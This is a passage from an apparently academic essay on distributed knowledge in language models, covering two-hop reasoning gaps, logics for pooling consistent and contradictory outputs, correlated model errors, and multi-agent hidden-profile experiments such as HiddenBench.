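If we treat each document as a member of a group, some of these tasks involve distributed knowledge in the strict sense. One task hides the values of variables that are each 0 or 1 and reveals only whether certain sums are odd or even. Suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. No single fact determines any variable, but together they imply that X1 is 1 and the others are 0. The coin task is different, because a hundred flips make a bias of 0.7 likely without ruling out 0.6. D_G leaves out this kind of inference, even though a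 model may be good at it.

Training probably rewards this inference but not the one about Russ and Hay, which would explain why a model manages only the first. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps the model predict thousands of distances, whereas linking Russ to Showing doesn't make any document about him easier to predict. In effect, training combined information that had been spread over many documents and made it available under a single prompt, so S_G now holds over the prompts and ordinary testing can find the information. Putting the documents in the prompt instead worked much worse. With up to 200 of them and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums.

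Models can also infer facts about themselves in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models learned from examples to choose the risky option and could then report that they were risky. But a model that names a pattern can't always use it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used disconnected facts that together identify Adolf Hitler to test versions of OLMo3-32B saved at different points in training. From two trillion tokens of training onward, the model gave the name about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that depended on the identity, such as where he was born, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. Testing one version may therefore be a poor way to predict how versions saved shortly before or after it will perform.

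Answers or documents that each look harmless can add up to a harmful whole.

### How far written reasoning closes the gap

When a model writes "the performer is John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input and goes through all the layers from the first, including those that look up facts about Lennon. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect without having the model write anything out. They made the upper and lower halves of their model share weights, and passed its internal state through those weights twice. The modified model could answer every type of two-hop question in their test.

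Written reasoning seems to reduce the gap much more in some models than in others. In the comparison above, o4-mini's gap was less than half of GPT-4o's, but DeepSeek-R1's was only ten points below DeepSeek-V3's. The reasoning models could write at most 2,000 tokens before answering. o4-mini and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between their gaps.

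*AgentCoMa* (2025) contains everyday problems that each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Models could usually do both steps separately, but the average compositionality gap was 29%, and it was as large for reasoning models as for the others. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models failed up to 18% of the time on questions that cross languages, even though they could answer both parts. The models behind the first two sets of figures date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap may well be smaller in their successors.

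A model that succeeds after thinking may not have combined any facts. Calderon and colleagues distinguish between deriving the answer from other facts, recalling an answer the model had already stored, and giving more varied answers, a few of which happen to be right. They think recall explains most of the benefit of thinking on their questions, which ask for single facts. Only derivation turns distributed knowledge into something that a single run produces.

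Written reasoning also requires the model to write both premises in the same run. If the model produces p only under an unusual prompt, it may never write p down while reasoning about q. Someone or something else then has to copy p from the answer to one prompt into the other prompt.

### Every consequence, however long the proof

It seems reasonable to credit the model with the name of the performer's wife, since anyone with the two answers can infer it at once. But D_G contains every consequence of the pooled answers, however hard it is to draw. This is the group version of the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes the problem for a single agent, which in the standard account knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows.

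Suppose that two prompts each elicit half of the 600-digit number from earlier, and that the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. The model then has distributed knowledge of the factors, because the two halves together determine them. But no known method makes finding them practical on ordinary computers, and some encryption relies on this difficulty. An evaluator who credited the model with everything in D_G would conclude that it could break such encryption, even though it had only recited the two halves of a number.

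The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that someone who overlooks an easy checkmate has a problem "of access, not ignorance". The position on the board determines that the move is bad, and the player can see the board. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) builds a decision theory for fragmented minds, in which new batches of "obvious" logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. Written reasoning works somewhat like this, because each line can make the next one obvious. No one knows of a short route like this for the 600-digit number.

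### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

The awareness condition described earlier can keep the factors out of the model's knowledge by limiting an agent's knowledge to statements it is aware of, but somebody has to decide which statements those are. Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness when the modeller doesn't know or care how an agent computes. For example, Alice can reason about whether an eavesdropper has read her message without knowing the eavesdropper's method. An evaluator usually cares about the method, because a list of the conclusions a model has reached so far doesn't predict which one it will reach next.

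Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed a different remedy, algorithmic knowledge, in 1994. An agent has an algorithm A that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when asked about a statement, and

K φ is true if and only if A(φ) = "Yes".

The algorithm is sound if its definite answers are correct. A "Yes" then means the agent's information settles φ, and a "No" means it doesn't. A "?" means the algorithm couldn't determine which.

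Halpern and Pucella apply this to someone who intercepts coded messages. The interceptor can split messages into parts and decode a message if they have the key, but cannot crack the code. The algorithm never produces the decoded text from the coded message alone, but produces it in one step when it also has the key. If one person holds the message and another holds the key, they are in the strict case from the start of the section, and this time the rules for combining what they hold are explicit.

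This definition is so flexible that, as *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* points out, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties until one restricts the kind of algorithm. The paper limits the algorithms to deduction from fixed rules, and calls the resulting knowledge feasible when the algorithm is efficient. An older version by Moses, described in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, requires only that some algorithm of a given class could compute the knowledge. For a single question this requirement would be far too weak, since there is always a fast program that prints the right answer. The evaluator therefore has to choose the algorithm without using the answer.

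### Giving the combining step a budget

For a language model, these ideas suggest the following rule. Let C be a combining step, meaning the person, program or model call that takes several outputs and draws one answer from them, and let b be its budget. Then:

**Credit φ to the model's pooled answers, relative to C and b, only if C reaches φ from those answers within b.**

The budget might be one model call, 10,000 tokens or an hour of an expert's time. If C can at least repeat what it receives, everything that some prompt elicits outright counts under the rule. If the pooled answers are true and C draws only valid conclusions from them, nothing outside D_G counts. The Yoko Ono answer counts with almost any budget, but no realistic budget is enough for the factors.

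Halpern and Pucella describe a way to account for limited resources in the possible-worlds model. Someone who hasn't worked out whether a number is prime starts with two worlds, one where it is prime and one where it isn't, although one of them is mathematically impossible. A test removes the worlds it can show to be impossible, and it removes more as its resources grow. Schwarz finds impossible worlds unhelpful because it is hard to describe the one needed for the overlooked checkmate. The rule for pooled answers refers only to what C produces, so it doesn't depend on whether impossible worlds are useful.

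With a budget, two of the axioms for D_G no longer hold. Credit isn't closed under deduction, since each step of a long proof may fit within the budget when the whole proof doesn't. Adding members to the group can also stop it from reaching a conclusion it could reach before. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models which could draw a conclusion from two premises in a prompt tended to guess at random when the prompt also included distracting premises. Llama 3 8B did better in the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, where it answered some questions correctly despite ten irrelevant pairs of facts, so the effect depends on the task. But an irrelevant answer always uses some of the budget. A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs, and a combining step that checks them one pair at a time may run out of budget before it reaches the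 right one.

The budget must therefore include the work of choosing which answers to combine. An evaluator who already knows q and supplies only the two relevant answers has done much of that work. The budget must also include the work of finding the prompts, since finding the one that elicits p may have taken days.

### Who deserves the credit?

Combining answers may also bring in outside knowledge. If a chemist reads two of a model's answers and draws a conclusion, the conclusion may depend on something that only the chemist knew. In that case, the conclusion isn't part of the model's distributed knowledge, even if it is true and the answers helped the chemist reach it.

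| Who or what combines the answers | What a success supports | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The model can reach q by this procedure | The model with the question but none of the pooled answers |
| A stronger model | The two models together can reach q | The stronger model alone |
| A skilled person | Someone with this skill can reach q with the model's help | Similar people without the model |

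It seems fair to credit a model with the combined conclusion if the same model combined the answers and a simple program chose which ones to combine. All the knowledge came from one set of weights, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the procedure. But this is still a claim about the model plus the procedure, because a user who asks a single question won't get the same result.

Using a stronger model to combine the answers needs more care, because it may already know q. Suppose that it answers 30% of a set of questions correctly alone and 80% with a weaker model's answers, while the weaker model gets only 15% right from the same answers. The weaker model's answers then add 50 percentage points, but only when the stronger model combines them, so the 80% shouldn't be credited to the weaker model alone. Leaving out one pooled answer at a time would help to show which answers contribute.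 If the stronger model still reaches q without p, it either didn't need p or supplied it from its own weights.

Whether to test skilled people depends on who will use the model. An evaluator concerned with what the public can do should ask ordinary users to combine the answers, since a specialist's success might reflect years of training. An evaluator concerned with what specialists could do should test specialists, and count their success as a capability of the specialist and the model together. Both evaluators also need to know how the same kind of person does without the model, because a specialist who could have reached q in an afternoon with a textbook has saved at most an afternoon by using it.

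## Pooling answers that contradict one another

The standard logic of knowledge assumes that the members of a group are never wrong. Language models are often wrong, and one model may give incompatible answers to the same question. Its pooled outputs are therefore beliefs at best, and the definition of distributed knowledge can fail when applied to them.

### How the intersection fails

In a logic of belief, the worlds an agent considers possible need not include the actual one. Let T_i be the set of worlds where everything stated in output i is true, and let T_G be the intersection of these sets over a group G of outputs. As with knowledge, G has distributed belief in φ when φ is true at every world in T_G.

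Suppose two samples both say that the Harbour Bridge is in Sydney, but one says it opened in 1931 and the other says 1932.

1. T_1 contains only worlds where the bridge opened in 1931, and T_2 contains only worlds where it opened in 1932.
2. No world belongs to both sets, so T_G is empty.
3. A statement fails to be a distributed belief only if it is false at some world in T_G. An empty set contains no such world, so every statement passes.

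The two samples therefore have distributed belief that the bridge is in Sydney, that it is in Oslo and that it doesn't exist. Logicians call this explosion. *Logics for Information Aggregation* (Lindqvist, 2023) shows that it affects even points on which everyone agrees. If all the members of a group believe that it is raining in Lisbon but disagree about something else, the group also has distributed belief that it isn't raining in Lisbon.

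Pooled beliefs can be inconsistent even if no member contradicts itself. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* assumes that each agent's beliefs are consistent, but still has to allow for inconsistent beliefs in the group. Adding members doesn't remove the inconsistency, because the intersection of an empty set with anything is empty. If one sample in a pool of a hundred contradicts the other 99, every statement follows from the pool.

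### Cautious and bold belief

One repair is to pool only outputs that are compatible. Call a subgroup consistent if at least one world fits everything its members believe. A consistent subgroup is maximal if adding any other member of G would make it inconsistent. Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2022), in *Cautious Distributed Belief*, use these subgroups to define a careful kind of group belief, and in *Variations on distributed belief* (2024) the same three logicians study a more permissive kind:

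- **Cautious distributed belief:** every maximal consistent subgroup of G has distributed belief in φ.
- **Bold distributed belief:** at least one maximal consistent subgroup of G has distributed belief in φ.

A maximal subgroup need not be large. A single member that contradicts everyone else forms a maximal consistent subgroup of one.

Both rules still combine information from different members. Suppose three prompts produce these outputs:

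1. Handel was born in Halle.
2. Halle is in Saxony-Anhalt.
3. Halle is in Saxony.

The second and third outputs contradict each other, but the first is compatible with either, so the maximal consistent subgroups are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The bold rule supports the conclusion that Handel came from what is now Saxony-Anhalt and, separately, that he came from Saxony. The cautious rule supports only what follows from both subgroups, which is that he was born in Halle and came from one of the two states. The bold rule yields the right answer, Saxony-Anhalt, which no single output contained, but it also yields a wrong one.

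Each rule gives up one of the principles that hold for distributed knowledge. With only the first two outputs, the cautious rule would have given Saxony-Anhalt, so the third output removed a conclusion. New members can also add conclusions by strengthening one side of a disagreement. In an example from Lindqvist and colleagues, agent a believes p and not q, while agent b believes q and has no view on p. The cautious rule gives neither p nor q. Then agent c joins, who believes p and has no view on q. The maximal consistent subgroups are now a with c and b with c, and both support p.

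Under the bold rule, adding members never removes a conclusion, but the conclusions can't always be combined. The rule supports "Halle is in Saxony-Anhalt" and "Halle is in Saxony" separately, but not their conjunction. It may also support p and "p implies q" without supporting q, if the two premises come from members who contradict each other.

| | Standard | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the group believe a contradiction? | When no world fits all the members | When every member contradicts itself | Never |
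| Do its beliefs include everything that follows from them jointly? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a new member remove a belief? | No | Yes | No |

Introspection also fails under the cautious rule, so a group may cautiously believe something without cautiously believing that it does. If no member rules out the actual world, all three notions are the same as distributed knowledge.

The results also depend on what counts as a member. Suppose one sample contains p and r, and another contains not-p and s. If each sample is a member, they cannot be pooled, and the cautious rule gives neither r nor s. If each statement is a member, r and s are compatible with both sides of the disagreement, so the cautious rule gives both. As Lindqvist notes, *A Logic of Explicit and Implicit Distributed Belief* uses maximal consistent sets of statements instead of sets of agents. Van De Putte and Klein (2018), in *Pointwise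 intersection in neighbourhood modal logic*, raise the similar question of whether it matters to keep track of which source supplied each piece of evidence. Splitting into statements seems better for a long answer with one slip, since one wrong date shouldn't disqualify twenty sound sentences. But splitting also separates a conclusion from the reasoning that led to it, so a bad conclusion may be kept after its premises have been refuted.

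Finding the subgroups can also take a lot of computation, so the combining step needs a limit here too. If twenty outputs form ten pairs, and the two outputs in each pair disagree about a different question, there are 2^10 = 1,024 maximal consistent subgroups.

### Weighing beliefs by strength

The cautious and bold rules ignore how many members believe something. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) count them in a logic of graded distributed belief. Each member has a belief base, a list of statements with a whole-number weight for each. The group's beliefs come from these lists in three steps:

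1. For each statement, add up the weights that the members give it.
2. For each world, add up the group's weights for all the statements that are false there. The total is the world's implausibility.
3. The group believes φ to degree k if φ is true at every world whose implausibility is at most k.

The group believes φ to degree k if φ still follows after one removes any set of statements with a total weight of up to k. Lorini and Rozplokhas also measure disagreement as the smallest total weight that one must remove to make the remaining statements consistent.

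Explosion still happens at low degrees. If the disagreement is 2, no world has an implausibility of 0 or 1, so the group believes everything to degree 1, and only beliefs of degree 2 or higher are informative. Adding the weights also assumes that the members are independent and should count equally, which is doubtful for samples from one model.

Other repairs need information that samples from one prompt lack. Some logicians give certain agents priority, but these samples offer no basis for a ranking. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) pools what the agents have observed instead of what they believe, then works out the unseen facts from the combined observations. Correct observations of one world cannot conflict, so the beliefs this method produces do not conflict either. If instances have read different documents, an evaluator could similarly pool the relevant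 passages instead of the instances' conclusions, although documents, unlike correct observations, may contradict each other. Samples from one prompt have no separate documents to pool.

### Five samples under each rule

Suppose three samples contain A and two contain B, where A and B are incompatible answers to the same question. All five also contain C, a claim about something else. The maximal consistent subgroups are the three samples with A and C and the two with B and C.

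For the graded rule, give every statement in every sample a weight of 1. Apart from worlds where A and B are both true, which are impossible, the least implausible worlds are:

| World | Statements that are false there | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A and C are true | B, twice | 2 |
| B and C are true | A, three times | 3 |
| Only C is true | A three times, B twice | 5 |
| Only A is true | B twice, C five times | 7 |

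The group therefore believes A to degree 2, "A or B" to degree 4 and C to degree 6. It believes B only to degree 1, like every other statement. The next table compares the rules, assuming that C is true.

| Rule | What it gives | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything | Useless | Useless |
| Cautious | C and "A or B" | All true | All true |
| Bold | A, B and C, but never A and B together | B is false | A is false |
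| Graded, degree 2 or higher | A, "A or B" and C | All true | A is false |
| Majority vote | A and C | All true | A is false |

Voting gives the most useful result when the majority is right, but a false answer when the majority is wrong. In both cases, the cautious rule gives only truths but doesn't answer the main question, and the bold rule includes the right answer but doesn't identify it. If C is false, every rule gives a false result, because no sample contradicts it.

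The cautious rule would have the same result if 99 samples gave A and one gave B. Over many samples it can yield almost nothing, since a model that occasionally makes a random error will eventually contradict each of its usual answers. It is probably better to first find the answers the model gives reliably under each prompt, for instance in nine samples out of ten, and then apply the rule across prompts. A contradiction then reflects a stable difference between prompts instead of one random error.

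### When separate votes contradict each other

Voting on each statement separately can produce a contradiction even if every sample is consistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas describe a committee whose members agree that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its research team is of a high standard. Suppose three samples from a model judge a proposal by this rule:

| | Innovative idea? | Strong team? | Fund it? |
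|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last follows the rule. In the last row, the majority accepts both conditions for funding but rejects the funding, although all three samples accept that the conditions are sufficient.

This is the central problem of the theory of judgment aggregation. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, for connected statements like these, no method can at once accept every combination of consistent judgments, treat all members alike, treat all statements alike and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments.

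An evaluator therefore has to give something up. Voting on the two conditions and deducing the rest leads to funding, while voting only on the last column leads to rejection. Voting on whole rows gives a three-way tie. An evaluator who uses the cautious rule gives up completeness. Because each sample contradicts the other two, the rule yields only what follows from all three. The evaluator learns that the proposal meets at least one condition.

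The graded rule doesn't settle the question either. If every entry in the table has a weight of 1 and the funding rule is fixed, the three worlds that each match one of the samples tie at an implausibility of 4. If the samples had stated only their judgments on the two conditions, the world where the project deserves funding would have an implausibility of 2 and the others at least 3, so the result would favour funding. Whether the samples included their conclusions shouldn't matter so much, since the conclusions follow from the judgments and the funding rule.

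An evaluator who votes on each sentence of several long answers could produce a composite that contradicts itself and that no sample gave. Deciding in advance whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion at least prevents the evaluator from picking whichever gives the result they prefer.

### Are agreeing outputs independent witnesses?

Voting and the graded rule both treat agreement as evidence of truth, which works well for independent witnesses. Samples from one prompt are drawn independently, but they all come from the same weights, so they share whatever mistakes the weights contain.

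Suppose a model prefers the right answer on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%, and gives its preferred answer in 90% of samples. A single sample is then right 74% of the time. If five samples agree, someone who treats them as independent pieces of evidence, each 74% reliable, would be about 99.5% confident in the answer. The correct figure is 80%, because the agreement makes it almost certain which answer the model prefers, but further samples cannot show whether that answer is right.

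This fits Bay and Yearick's finding that almost all the correlation between attempts came from differences between problems. Rephrasing a question can show whether the answer depends on the wording, so agreement across prompts is somewhat better evidence than agreement across samples. But rephrasing cannot reveal an error that the model learned from its training text and repeats under every wording.

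Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, all or very nearly all pairs agreed more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance rate. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, so the models an evaluator would most like to consult are less independent of each other.

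An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. Each question had ten options. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong ones, the most popular wrong answer would have been chosen by about 23% of them. The actual share varied by question, spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which are probably more common among questions that every model gets "wrong".

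*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, shows the effect on voting. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 independent voters were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. Unless most of the models were right less than 70% of the time, shared errors must have made the vote much less accurate.

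At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. In the terms used here, this result shows at most that "somebody knows". It may not show even that, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of them.

Shared errors also cause trouble when a model does the combining. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how often a model adopts a wrong answer that another source offers it. If the source is wrong at rate ε, its errors become the model's own answers at the rate

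Λ = ε × (the average probability that the model adopts one of the source's wrong answers).

The paper finds that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when it already gives that answer more support relative to the right one. Two sources with the same error rate can therefore mislead the model at different rates. As an invented example, suppose both sources are wrong 10% of the time, and the model adopts the wrong answer it already supports most 60% of the time but a random wrong answer only 5% of the time. A source whose errors always match the model's most supported wrong answer then misleads it in 6% of cases, and a source with random errors misleads it in 0.5%. The ordering of these two rates follows from the paper's result.

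When a model combines its own outputs, it is easier to assign credit for a success, but the errors in those outputs are likely to be the ones the model rates most plausible. A different model would probably catch more of them, though perhaps not many more if it comes from the same developer.

### Searching for an answer and relying on one

The bold rule suits a search for what might be in a model. If one output in a hundred contains a step of a dangerous procedure and another contains the next step, the bold rule can join them as long as the two are compatible, however many other outputs disagree. Its conclusions are only candidates, and someone still has to test them with an accurate check, as with a high pass@k. If a bold search with a large budget finds nothing, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the procedure than a failed vote, because a vote discards rare answers.

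The cautious rule suits statements that someone will act on and that could do serious harm if wrong. A pharmacist who learns that a model's outputs support two different doses knows to look the dose up, whereas a vote would have hidden the disagreement. Voting is reasonable when someone has to choose a single answer, a mistake would do little harm, and the model's errors are scattered over many options. None of these rules can detect a mistake that all the outputs share, which requires a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as running the program or consulting the pharmacy's reference book.

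## What cooperating instances learn by exchanging messages

All the pooling rules so far need someone outside the group to collect the outputs. Instances that have read different documents can also pool their knowledge themselves by exchanging messages. How much of their distributed knowledge they reach this way depends on what their messages can contain and what they choose to include.

### When a group cannot say what it knows

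In the 1990s, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, asked whether talking is always enough. Let K(i) be the set of all statements that member i knows. Their *principle of full communication* holds if

whenever D_G φ is true, φ follows logically from K(1) ∪ … ∪ K(m).

They give the example of three computer scientists who have each proved one lemma of a famous theorem and can prove the theorem if they meet at a conference and exchange lemmas. They doubt that group knowledge is useful if the members cannot turn it into something one of them knows, but the standard definition, which intersects the members' relations, allows group knowledge of this kind.

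Four worlds are enough for a counterexample. In this one, a vault has a light that is either red or green. Agent 1 can see the light. Agent 2 can't, but has read the manual, which says whether red means open or shut. Their language has one basic statement, q ("the vault is open"), which they can combine with "not", "and" and "agent i knows that". It has no words for colours or manuals.

| World | Vault | Light | Agent 1 cannot rule out | Agent 2 cannot rule out |
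|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Open | Red | x1, z1 | x1, z2 |
| x2 | Open | Green | x2, z2 | x2, z1 |
| z1 | Shut | Red | x1, z1 | x2, z1 |
| z2 | Shut | Green | x2, z2 | x1, z2 |

Suppose x1 is the actual world. It is the only world on both agents' lists, so the group has distributed knowledge that the vault is open. But neither agent can tell the other anything that would reveal this. In all four worlds, each agent considers one open vault and one shut vault possible. Neither knows whether the vault is open, each knows that the other doesn't know, and so on. Every statement in the language therefore has the same truth value at x1 as at x2, and at z1 as at z2. Anything agent 1 knows at x1 must be true at x1 and z1, and so at x2 and z2 as well. The same goes for agent 2. Everything they could tell each other is true in all four worlds, including the two where the vault is shut, so it doesn't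 imply that the vault is open.

A word for "red" would solve the problem. Agent 1 could then say that the light is red, and agent 2 could say that the vault is open if and only if the light is red. More generally, van der Hoek and colleagues prove that full communication holds in any model with finitely many worlds if any two of them differ on some statement the agents can make. In such a model an agent can describe any set of worlds, so it can tell the others which possibilities to rule out.

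### Twelve definitions of sharing

Galimullin and Kuijer treat the intersection definition and full communication as two possibilities among many. They ask four questions about how a group might share its information:

- **Form:** Do the members exchange statements, or do they share information in some way that needs no language?
- **Amount:** Does each member contribute one statement or infinitely many?
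- **Order:** Do they all speak at once or take turns?
- **Who must learn:** Is it enough if one member ends up knowing φ, or must all of them know it?

The combinations that make sense give 12 definitions. Many are equivalent, which leaves five different notions. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to satisfy.

| How the members share | Who must learn φ | Definitions covered |
|---|---|---|
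| One statement each, at once or in turns | Makes no difference | 4 |
| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an endless sequence | All members | 2 |
| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an endless sequence | At least one member | 2 |
| Infinitely many statements, in turns that may go on after an endless sequence | Makes no difference | 2 |
| Without language | Makes no difference | 2 |

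The top row is equivalent to full communication, and the bottom row is the intersection definition.

Taking turns doesn't help in the top row because a member can always replace a conclusion that depends on what others will say with a conditional statement. Suppose agent a knows p and agent b knows "p implies q". Agent b could wait for a to speak and then announce q, but if b says "p implies q" at the same moment as a says p, both can work out q. For the same reason, it makes no difference who must learn φ. If only one member would learn it, that member can say in advance, "If what you are about to tell me is true, then so is φ."

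The middle rows matter only when the information is infinite. Suppose two agents each hold an endless list of yes-or-no facts, and r is true if the lists are identical. No finite statement can convey a whole list, so the agents can't establish r with one statement each. Language models have finite contexts, so this case doesn't arise for them. If there are finitely many worlds and the members' statements can distinguish them all, the top and bottom rows coincide, and so do all 12 definitions.

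In experiments, the format of a conversation matters more than these definitions suggest. Each definition is met if some exchange would work, whether or not the members would find it.

### Text or internal states

Galimullin and Kuijer mention merging neural networks as one way to share information without language. Language model instances can either send each other text or pass on their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. A second instance with the same weights could use those numbers as if it had computed them itself.

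When instances share weights and differ only in the text they have read, sending text loses no information in principle, since each can quote its context word for word. The vault problem doesn't arise, because an instance can quote a sentence even if it can't otherwise describe what it learned from the sentence. Passing on activations might save computation, but in the standard logic it adds no information.

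Instances usually send summaries, which can leave out details that another instance needs. Images and recordings are closer to the vault case, because an instance that describes a photograph may omit something it has no good words for, although it could send the file instead.

### Statements that sharing makes false

Even perfect sharing doesn't let the members know everything that was distributed knowledge among them. For example, "p is true and agent 2 does not know p" stops being true once agent 2 learns p. Ågotnes and Wáng deal with such statements using an operation they call *resolution*. The formula Res_G φ means "φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information". It holds if φ is true in a new model where every member of G has the group's joint relation R_G and everyone else's relation is unchanged.

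Sharing doesn't change plain facts, so Res_G p is true exactly when p is. For a member i of the group, Ågotnes and Wáng prove that

Res_G K_i φ ↔ D_G Res_G φ.

After sharing, a member i of the group G knows φ if and only if G had distributed knowledge that φ would be true after sharing. For a plain fact p, this reduces to Res_G K_i p ↔ D_G p, so after sharing the members know exactly the plain facts that were distributed knowledge before.

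Suppose instance b has read in a log that a disk has failed, and instance a hasn't. The pair has distributed knowledge that the disk has failed and that a doesn't know it. By the result for plain facts, a knows about the failure after sharing. This makes the whole statement false, so the two instances can learn only that it used to be true. An evaluator who asks a group "Which of you doesn't know about the disk?" therefore has to specify whether the question is about before or after the discussion, because the correct answer may change.

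Under resolution, once all the agents have shared everything, they have the same relation, so whatever is distributed knowledge among them is also common knowledge. Instances come close to this when they share a transcript and each can see all the others reading it.

The order in which instances meet can change what each one learns, though in theory the order of statements within a meeting makes no difference. Suppose instances 1 and 2 share everything they know, and then 2 and 3 do the same. Instances 2 and 3 now have all the information, but instance 1 lacks what 3 knew. If the meetings happen in the opposite order, instance 3 lacks what 1 knew.

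### Hidden profile tasks

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus designed decision tasks in which a group needs to share information to find the right option. Researchers now call these *hidden profile tasks*. All members know some of the same facts, and these favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, which point to the right option once the group combines them.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used this design to build HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In one task, four agents must choose between three places to evacuate to. All of them know the following:

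- A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. A mudslide has blocked the trails, and the school there is usable but lacks privacy.

Each agent also has one private fact:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
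| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The right answer is North Hill. The first two private facts imply that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two imply that the tunnel is impassable. No agent alone can rule out either route, and the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. Given some common sense about dams and fires, the group has distributed knowledge of the answer, but no member knows it.

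The agents vote, discuss the question and vote again. Nobody tells them that their information differs. A group's score is the share of its agents that choose the right option. For comparison, a single agent receives all the facts at the start and answers without discussion.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, of which they kept 57. To qualify, a task had to be easy for GPT-4.1 with all the facts (at least 80% correct) and hard with only one agent's facts (at most 20%). This selection guarantees a large gap between the two conditions, but not that discussion will fail to close it, because they selected the tasks before any agents had talked.

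### What the groups found out

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, with ten runs of each task. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

The groups did no better than picking at random among the three options, which would score 33%. Before the discussion, only 8.2–21.7% of votes were right, depending on the model, because the shared facts led the agents to favour a wrong option. Many groups then agreed on that option during the discussion.

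Models that did well on the tasks by themselves didn't reliably do well in a group. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in a group, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, though it scored 98.1% when given all the facts. GPT-5-nano did very slightly worse after discussion than before. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when given all the facts.

People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues recruited 96 people online and put them in groups of four to work on three of the tasks, which GPT-4.1 also attempted. Each group had 15 minutes to chat. Each person earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group got it right.

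| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using the full set of facts but worse at assembling it. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the outer columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. But in another test, apparently on the same three tasks, groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash instances scored 88.9%, well above the human groups.

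### Sharing facts and using them

A group could fail because the private facts never come up, or because the agents hear them and don't draw the conclusion. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in two ways. In one, which they call forced disclosure, each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. In the other, an additional agent summarised the discussion after every round. They tried both changes, as well as a structured discussion, on 18 of the tasks.

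| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% | not reported |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not reported |

Forced disclosure only puts the facts where every agent can read them, without helping with the reasoning, and that was nearly enough to solve the tasks. So the instances could draw the conclusion, but in an ordinary discussion they didn't share the facts it depends on. This is almost the reverse of the two-hop failures described earlier, where models could state both facts but failed to combine them. Those facts were in the weights, whereas here they end up as text in the context, which models handle much better.

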